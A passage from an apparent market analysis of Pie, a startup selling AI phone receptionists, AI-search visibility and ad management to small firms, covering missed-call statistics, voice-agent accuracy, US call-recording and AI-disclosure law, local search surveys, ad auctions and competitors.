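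The study has no comparison group, and its authors work at or are connected with the practice. The practice reported 400 to 500 calls a day, all answered first by the AI, but the system logged only about 64 "communication encounters" a day, roughly one for every seven calls, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The study also didn't track whether new patients' inquiries led to visits, and clinic staff still had to enter the appointments. The results support the claim that an AI can take and sort messages for a busy office, but they don't show that it can book appointments by itself.

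### How many calls do small firms miss?

Sellers of AI receptionists often claim that small businesses fail to answer 62% of their calls. The figure comes from *Why do SMB owners want more calls as a result of SEO*, a post on a forum for search marketers by 411Locals, a marketing firm that studied 85 businesses. A person answered 37.8% of calls, a machine answered another 37.8%, and 24.3% got no answer. The 62% combines the last two groups, so most of the callers counted as unanswered could have left a message.

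Two other popular claims are that 85% of missed callers never call back and that missed calls cost a small business $126,000 a year. Nestler (2026), in *The State of SMB Missed Calls 2026*, looked for the original research and found none. Nestler sells AI phone agents, and so had a reason to want the numbers to be true.

Other estimates vary widely:

| Source | Businesses | Calls missed |
|---|---|---|
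| 411Locals | 85 small businesses | 62%, including voicemail |
| Google's *CallJoy’s new agent helps small businesses answer calls* | Local businesses | Nearly half |
| MightyCall | Businesses in a study it cites | 34% |
| Marchex's *Up to 21% of Automotive Service Customer Calls Go Unanswered* | Large auto service chains | Nearly 10% at the best locations, up to 21% elsewhere |

All four companies sold phone or marketing services, and they counted missed calls differently. Marchex, for example, includes calls that staff answered but mishandled. An owner can get a better number for free by counting the missed calls in last month's phone records.

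A missed call isn't always a lost sale, because some callers are selling something and others call back later or book online. A salon also tends to miss calls when it is busiest, so it may have no openings that day. The agent is worth paying for if it persuades a Saturday caller to come on a quiet Tuesday.

The Los Angeles salon needs about $900 in extra monthly sales to cover Pie's fee. At $75 an appointment, that is twelve bookings it would otherwise have lost. A shop that misses 100 calls a month might well recover twelve bookings, but one that misses 15 probably won't.

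### Mistakes, accents and callers who want a person

If an agent quotes $35 for a $55 manicure, the owner will often have to honor the lower price, whether or not the law requires it, because $20 isn't worth an argument at the till. She may also have little legal defense. US law generally allows automated systems to make contracts on a business's behalf. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him.

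Owners can limit the damage by having the agent quote prices from a fixed list and not letting it grant discounts or refunds. This makes the agent less flexible, but few people calling a salon need that flexibility.

Accents are harder to handle. In Ray and colleagues' retail tasks, varied accents cut the share of tasks completed from 48% to 30% for xAI's system and from 71% to 60% for OpenAI's, but only from 45% to 44% for Google's. The accents came from synthetic voices, and all three systems date from February 2026 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current products. Still, a salon in Queens, where many customers speak English as a second language, should test Front Desk with some of those customers before relying on it.

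Noise at the caller's end matters more than noise in the shop, since the agent isn't there. In a September test, Meyer and colleagues played different sounds behind the caller. Street noise did no harm, but a television cut the completion rate from 39% to 9%, because agents mistook the broadcast for the customer and sometimes replied to it. Some of the systems had their noise filters turned off, so a better setup might prevent some of these failures.

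Ray and colleagues compared the voice agents with text-based AI. People also mishear names over hair dryers, so a fair comparison would give a busy stylist the same calls. Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable to assume that a good receptionist handles calls better than the agent, and that the agent is better than voicemail.

Some callers want to speak to a person. At the neurology practice they could ask for one at any time, but a salon's agent often answers because nobody is free. The salon can realistically offer only a callback, which someone then has to make. A missed callback matters much more at a clinic than at a salon. In *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses*, Corbeels (2026) uses a stroke patient's failed calls to argue that businesses need a way for callers to reach a person before they switch such a system on.

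An honest introduction may also affect how callers react. In *Justification for AI Use*, Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a field experiment in which an AI arranges appointments by phone for a large technology company. The AI gives some people a reason for its use, such as earlier appointments, and the experiment tests whether they are more likely to book.

The effect on reception jobs depends on whether a business has a receptionist. A three-chair salon that lets calls go unanswered has no reception job to cut, and its staff may be glad of fewer interruptions, but a larger office does have jobs to cut. Espinosa and colleagues estimated labor savings of $216,500 a year, enough to pay five people about $43,000 each. That estimate comes from a financial model, not payroll records, but it shows the kind of savings a larger customer would hope for.

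### US law on incoming calls

Voice agents usually record or transcribe calls, so wiretapping law applies. Federal law allows a recording if one party to the call consents, and the business can be that party. California, Florida, Pennsylvania, Washington and several other states generally require everyone's consent. A groomer near a state line can't tell where each caller is, so it's simplest to announce the recording at the start of every call.

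The announcement should also cover the company that supplies the agent. In August 2025, a federal judge in California let a Domino's customer proceed with a lawsuit against ConverseNow, whose AI had answered her call to order a pizza. She argued that the company had listened in without her consent. The judge found it plausible that ConverseNow counted as an outsider to the call, because it could use what callers said to improve its own products. The ruling didn't decide who was right. California allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Lightspeed says Pie gets better with each business it serves. If Pie uses recorded calls to improve its product, a caller could make the same argument against it.

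No general federal law requires a business to tell callers that they are speaking to an AI, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against deception. Some states have stricter rules. Utah requires a business to answer honestly when a customer clearly asks whether they are speaking to an AI, and Maine passed a law in 2025 that requires notice if a reasonable person would otherwise believe they were dealing with a human. A business can disclose both the AI and the recording in one opening sentence.

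Some firms have extra duties when they handle health information. The federal privacy law HIPAA covers most medical and dental practices, which need a written agreement with any vendor that handles patients' information for them. It doesn't normally cover nail salons, groomers or repair shops. But Washington State restricts how ordinary businesses collect and share health details, such as a pregnancy or injury that a massage client may mention when she books.

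Outgoing calls fall under stricter rules. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an artificial voice, and the Federal Communications Commission confirmed in February 2024 that this includes AI-generated voices. A business generally needs the customer's prior consent for such a call, and written consent if the call is marketing. Violations cost $500 each, or up to $1,500 if deliberate. An agent that only answers the phone doesn't trigger these rules. But if the salon later has it call 200 past customers without their written consent to fill a slow Tuesday, the owner could owe at least $100,000.

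## How small firms are found today, and who else sells that help

Front Desk can only answer the calls a shop gets, and most customers still find local businesses through Google. Nearly half of American consumers say they have asked an AI tool to recommend a local business, but call-tracking companies can trace very few calls to AI assistants. Map advertising therefore probably brings Pie's customers more business today than AI Search does, though use of assistants is growing quickly.

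### What people say they do

The most useful recent surveys come from BrightLocal, Yext and SOCi, which all sell marketing tools to local businesses or chains. BrightLocal ran two in 2026. In February, *Local Consumer Review Survey 2026* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the share of American adults using AI tools for local recommendations had risen from 6% to 45% in a year. EMARKETER's *Consumers are starting local searches on Google, then scattering* (2026) covers the second survey, from July, which was limited to people who had recently searched online for a local business. Yext's *The Tipping Point is Already Here* (2026) reports on five countries, including the United States. SOCi's Damian Rollison presented the company's survey results on a podcast, Near Media's *The Verification Loop*.

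| Survey | Americans surveyed | Say they use AI to find or research local businesses |
|---|---|---|
| BrightLocal, February | 1,002 | 45% in the past year |
| BrightLocal, July | 1,227 | 31% monthly |
| Yext, spring | 1,120 | 47% in the past month |
| SOCi, September | 625 | 52% in the past 30 days |

The monthly figures range from 31% to 52%, probably in part because BrightLocal asked about recommendations while SOCi asked about any research on a local business. SOCi also cut about 1,000 responses to 625 so that every age and income group counted equally. That overrepresents wealthy households, which use AI more, though Rollison said the adjustment made little difference.

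Google is still well ahead in local search. In BrightLocal's July survey, 52% of people began their latest local search on Google Search and 9% on Google Maps, and 71% used Google at some point, according to EMARKETER's *Google holds local search dominance as consumers compare sources before buying*. SOCi found that 59% of consumers used map apps for local searches and 36% used review sites, the group that includes Yelp. BrightLocal's *Nearly Half of Consumers are Asking AI for Business Recommendations* reports that AI tools now rank ahead of Yelp as a source of recommendations. But Google and AI tools overlap, since 23% of those surveyed had used AI Mode, which is part of Google Search.

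The starting point also depends on the trade and the customer's income. According to Rollison, people looking for fuel or car services were especially likely to begin in a map app, which suits the repair shops Pie reaches through Tekmetric. Yext found that among the top fifth of American earners, AI had passed Google as the place to start a local search.

Few people act on an AI assistant's answer alone. In BrightLocal's July survey, 18% of AI users felt ready to contact a recommended business without checking further. SOCi put the figure at 19%, and Yext put it at 5% across five countries. Most people look at reviews, the business's website or Google first, so a salon with poor reviews could lose the customer even after ChatGPT recommends it.

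### What phone and web records show

*What 20M calls reveal about the future of customer discovery* (Wood, 2025) reports that CallRail, a call-tracking company, analyzed nearly 20 million calls and traced 0.073% of them to AI search, or about one in 1,370. At that rate, a salon that gets 300 calls a month would get one from AI search every four or five months. Law firms had the highest share, at only 0.175%.

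Pie says it has brought 100,000 calls to small businesses. At CallRail's average rate, 73 of those would have come from AI search. Even if Pie's work made such calls ten times as common, more than 99,000 would still have come from somewhere else, presumably mostly from advertising.

Search engines also get more web traffic than AI chatbots. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Isn’t Replacing Google, It’s Layering On Top* (2026) cites figures from the web analytics company Similarweb showing an average of 3.3 billion monthly visitors worldwide for search and 655 million for AI chatbots. Of ChatGPT's 494 million users between March and May, 461 million also used Google. Google's share of American desktop searches fell from 77% to 74% during 2025, but PPC Land reported that most of the loss went to Amazon, Bing, YouTube and smaller sites.

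The surveys and the call records can both be right, because the share of people who use AI to find local businesses can be much larger than the share of calls that come from AI. Suppose 100 people each look for a local business 50 times a year, and 45 of them use an AI assistant for two of those searches. AI then handles 90 of 5,000 searches, or 1.8%. If every search ends in a call, but only 18% of the AI searches lead to a call straight from the answer, about 0.3% of the calls will appear in the records as coming from AI.

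Some of the remaining callers also chose a business because of AI. PPC Land points out that when a customer gets a salon's name from ChatGPT and later looks up the number on Google, there is usually no record of the ChatGPT step. CallRail's data also come from 2025, before much of the growth reported in the surveys. AI assistants therefore influence more calls than the records show, but nothing suggests that they influence close to 45% of them.

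Mike Blumenthal, one of Near Media's hosts, noted that people mostly return to businesses they already trust, and search when they have an emergency, move to a new city or need an unfamiliar service. This limits what search marketing can do for a salon with a loyal clientele, but such marketing helps a new salon near a large apartment building.

### Free places and paid places on the map

A shop can appear on Google Maps without paying. A salon, for example, can improve its chances by listing all its services and collecting reviews, but it can't do much about distance. If it is two miles from the searcher, it may rank below an equally good salon around the corner, though it can still appear by buying an advertisement.

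Between November 2025 and January 2026, the share of tracked mobile keywords for which Google's local pack contained a sponsored listing rose from under 3% to about 22%, according to PPC Land. The figures come from 1,200 mobile ranking reports. Marketers choose which keywords to track and may favor ones that attract advertisers, so the share across all local searches could be lower. The figures also don't measure how many people tapped the ads.

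Even so, the change makes Growth easier to sell. A groomer who used to be first in the local pack may now appear below a competitor's ad, and buying an ad is the quickest response. The groomer then spends part of the advertising budget to recover customers who used to arrive for free. Apple is reportedly preparing to sell ads in its Maps app too.

### How an auction sets the price of a click

Google sells most search advertising by auction, and the advertiser pays when someone clicks. Roughly, Google ranks the ads by multiplying each shop's highest bid by a quality score, which reflects how likely people are to click the ad and how well it fits the search. The highest-ranked ads get the available places, and each shop pays just enough per click to stay ahead of the one below.

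Suppose three salons bid on "gel manicure near me" and Google has two places to sell:

| Salon | Highest bid | Quality score | Bid × quality | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.00 | 8 | 24 | 20 ÷ 8 = $2.50 |
| B | $4.00 | 5 | 20 | 12 ÷ 5 = $2.40 |
| C | $2.00 | 6 | 12 | No ad shown |

Salon A comes first although B bid more, because people are more likely to click A's ad. With a budget of $15 a day, A gets six clicks. Better photos or a more specific ad would raise A's quality score and lower the price it pays per click, so good advertising software can save a shop money without changing its bid.

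Competitors can also raise the price. If B increases its bid to $4.60, its result rises to 23, and A must pay $2.88 to stay first. A's $15 then buys five clicks instead of six.

This is awkward if both salons use Pie, because a higher bid for B makes A's clicks more expensive, and Google collects the extra money. Pie's software also chooses which competitors to target, and Pie hasn't said publicly what it does when a competitor is also a customer.

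Yelp and Nextdoor also sell advertising by the click, with their own rules for ranking ads. Google's Local Services Ads, which cover trades such as plumbing and lawn care, have traditionally charged for each lead, meaning a call or message from a potential customer. In August 2026, Google began moving some of these advertisers into its main advertising system.

A shop that pays per lead doesn't pay for clicks that produce no inquiry. If a click costs $2.50 and a lead costs $20, paying per click is cheaper only when more than one click in eight becomes a lead. But not every lead becomes a sale. If half of the $20 leads book, each booking costs $40, which is more than many salons could afford for a $75 appointment unless the customer came back.

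### Do customers from AI assistants buy more?

Sellers of GEO often argue that AI assistants send few customers but unusually good ones. Invoca (2026), a call-tracking company, analyzed more than 70 million calls and found that 49% of answered calls from ChatGPT were leads. Google Business Profiles, the next-best channel, reached 43%, and the average across all channels was 38%.

ChatGPT's advantage is smaller for sales and bookings. 40% of its leads bought or booked something on the call, compared with 42% of all leads. For every 100 answered calls, that is about 20 sales or bookings from ChatGPT callers and 16 from callers in general. Invoca doesn't publish the number of ChatGPT calls, but it describes the volume as very low and advises against moving much of an advertising budget toward AI yet. That advice is more credible because Invoca sells software for measuring such calls and would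 benefit from excitement about them.

In 2025, AI search supplied 0.5% of visits to the website of Ahrefs, which makes software for search marketers, but 12.1% of its signups, according to PPC Land. Those visitors signed up at 23 times the rate of visitors from ordinary search. But these are one company's signups, and marketers looking for search software are probably among the heaviest users of AI assistants, so the result is very weak evidence about people looking for a nail salon.

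A much larger study, *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, suggests the opposite. It used sales data from 973 online shops for the year ending in mid-2025. ChatGPT supplied less than 0.2% of their traffic, and its visitors bought less often than visitors from every other channel except paid social media. Visitors from unpaid search were 13% more likely to buy than those from ChatGPT, although that gap disappeared in some alternative tests. ChatGPT did better for complicated products. If the same is true of services, its referrals might be worth more to a repair shop than to a nail salon.

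All these figures describe people who arrived from an assistant, and some of them might have found the business anyway. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) tried to measure what the recommendation itself changed. It used a panel of people who had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The study picked out cases where an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had not searched for it or visited its pages in the previous week. It then compared that person's next seven days with seven-day periods that began two, three and four weeks earlier.

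| Action within seven days | Earlier periods | After the recommendation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | +4.3 points |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% | +2.4 points |
| Viewed the brand on a retailer's site | 0.8% | 1.8% | +1.0 point |

Someone who asks about running watches may already be planning to buy one, which could explain some of the increase. Iannelli and Ai therefore looked at competing brands that the same answers did not mention. Searches for those brands rose by only 0.6 points, compared with 4.4 for the recommended brands in the same comparison. A passing mention had less than half the effect of a recommendation. In a broader analysis of all mentions, a brand's position in the answer made little difference.

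The researchers couldn't rule out that users already had a particular brand in mind when the conversation began, and they didn't observe purchases. They also work for Scrunch AI, which sells GEO services and didn't disclose the panel's size. Still, two other studies found effects in the same direction. Profound estimated that visits to a brand's website rose by 2.07 percentage points after ChatGPT introduced the brand. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT recommendations drive more brand website visits* reports that Similarweb found users were 2.5 times as likely to visit a brand ChatGPT had recommended as they were to visit a direct competitor. Neither company ran a randomized experiment, and Profound also sells GEO services.

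The effect is large enough to matter to a national brand but small for one salon. Suppose 1,000 people in a town ask ChatGPT for a nail salon each month, and AI Search doubles the share of answers that include a particular salon from 8% to 16%. The salon gets 80 more recommendations. If each one raises the chance that a person searches for the salon by name by 4.3 percentage points, about three more people do so. If half of them book a $75 appointment, the salon gains about $130 a month in sales, well short of the $359 that the Los Angeles salon pays Pie. However, Iannelli and Ai studied well-known brands, and someone who needs a salon on Friday may be much readier to act than someone comparing watches.

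The study also points to a problem in measuring Pie's results. People who acted on a recommendation usually searched for the brand on Google and almost never clicked a link in the answer. A salon that bought both AI Search and Growth could therefore pay for an ad click from someone who was already searching for it by name because ChatGPT had recommended it. Any resulting sale would raise Growth's measured return on ad spend and would not be attributed to AI Search.

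An owner can watch for this by counting searches for the shop's name. *The Signal* (2026), from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, recommends the same measure, adjusted for other advertising that might raise the count.

### Companies selling similar help

The largest GEO companies mostly serve big brands. Profound, which Lightspeed also backs, has raised $155 million in total and has more than 700 enterprise customers, including Target and Walmart, Fortune reported in February. Its software tracks how a brand and its competitors appear in AI assistants' answers, and Profound has begun selling AI agents that write marketing copy. Peec AI, which The Next Web names as a rival to Pie, also tracks brands in AI answers.

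These companies could build a cheaper version for salons, but they would need more than software. Target has marketing staff who can read a dashboard and act on it, while a nail salon needs someone to do that work for it. Profound would also need a way to reach thousands of owners who each pay a few hundred dollars a month.

Companies that already serve small firms are a more immediate threat. GlossGenius, which provides booking and payment software for beauty businesses, renamed itself Genius AI in July and raised $44 million at a $1.15 billion valuation. *Twin sisters built GlossGenius into the latest female-founded unicorn* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reported that 125,000 businesses use it and that its annual revenue is approaching $200 million. The company plans to use AI to run more of a service business's daily work. It already has salons' appointment and payment records, which Pie has to get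 through partners or from the salons themselves.

Its figures also suggest that many salons are too small for Pie. Genius AI handles $7 billion in sales a year, or about $56,000 per business. For a hairdresser with that much in sales, a $359 monthly fee would be nearly 8% of sales.

Netic targets a different group, including electricians, roofers and larger home-service companies. It raised $23 million in a round led by the venture firm Founders Fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *Founders Fund Backs Startup Bringing AI to Plumbers and Roofers* (2025). Chris Hoffmann, who runs one such company, said sellers of AI tools had bombarded him with pitches for years. His experience supports Pie's decision to sell through industry-specific software.

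Localogy also places Pie alongside Thryv, which sells marketing and management software to small firms, and Vendasta, which offers them "AI employees". SOCi does similar work for franchisees, including automated replies to customers. A competitor that already offers two of Pie's three services could add the third.

### What the platforms offer directly

Google gives every eligible business a free profile and lets it buy ads without an agency. Its advertising software can set bids automatically and now uses AI to identify leads from the content of phone calls. Nextdoor also has automated bidding, and PPC Land reported that the feature cut the cost per click by 75% in a British trial. Both companies therefore give away part of what Growth does.

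In July 2025, Google also began offering to have its AI phone several local firms for a customer and ask their prices. Invoca counted four times as many of these calls in November as in October, according to PYMNTS's *New Invoca Study Finds Pricing Request Phone Calls From Google’s AI Surged* (2025). Businesses missed 26% of the calls and gave no price on 48% of those they answered, so only about 38% of the calls produced a price. At a salon that uses Front Desk, an AI system could answer Google's call and quote the price of a manicure.

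Yelp sells advertising, as well as a phone agent for restaurants. In January 2026 it agreed to pay about $270 million for Hatch, which automates follow-up with people who contact service businesses. Yelp could offer a repair shop ads, conversations with customers and follow-up messages without involving Pie.

OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal reported that Similarweb found ads in 14% of American desktop chats in May 2026 and 26% in June. Criteo, an advertising company that places brands' ads there, said more than 80% of traffic from the ads came from new customers. Companies that sell the ads benefit from such figures, and some new customers might have bought without seeing an ad. Small firms can also buy ChatGPT ads through the marketing company Scorpion, according to Localogy.

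Advertising could reduce the value of AI Search. If ChatGPT filled the most visible part of its local answers with paid listings, as Google has been doing in the local pack, a free recommendation would attract less attention. Pie could respond by buying ChatGPT ads for its customers, but those customers would then be paying for visibility that Pie had offered to win without ads.

### A lasting business or a feature?

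The Next Web asked whether helping firms appear in ChatGPT would last as a business or become a feature of the big platforms. Tracking AI answers looks like the easiest part for the platforms to take over. Google Analytics started reporting visits from AI assistants separately in May 2026, and OpenAI could give a salon a more accurate count of how often ChatGPT names it than any outside company can. OpenAI could also let owners correct their own details in ChatGPT, which would replace some of Pie's work on listings.

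The platforms can hurt Pie without copying it, because they set the rules and collect the advertising money. If clicks became 25% more expensive, Mercury Fund's reported 7x return would fall to 5.6x. A groomer on MoeGo's minimum plan with a 40% margin would then need 66% of the credited sales to be incremental to break even, up from 53%. Pie could do little except move the ad spending elsewhere.

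Pie's ability to move money between platforms is also the best argument that it will last. Google has no reason to tell a groomer to shift spending to Yelp, and Yelp has no reason to recommend Nextdoor. An independent company can give that advice, as long as it doesn't earn more from one platform than from another. In the July survey, 75% of people used more than one channel in a single local search, which supports the need for such advice.

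Free tools also don't help owners who never use them. Murphy cites BrightLocal research that found only 35% of small and medium-sized businesses had a Google Business Profile, which is free. Some of the others may not need one, but many owners presumably lack the time or don't know where to begin. For decades, agencies have made a living helping such owners, even as Google improved its own tools. Pie can probably do the same if its software does the work for them rather than just displaying more numbers.

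Vertical software companies are probably a bigger danger to Pie than Google or OpenAI. They already have the customers and those customers' records, and they can see how much money Pie makes from their users. Since MoeGo Ads doesn't carry Pie's name, MoeGo could switch to another supplier without most groomers noticing. Building a replacement would take longer, because MoeGo would need to connect to several ad platforms and learn how to run campaigns on each. A small software company may prefer to keep sharing the revenue with Pie, but one as large as Genius AI has the money to do the work itself.
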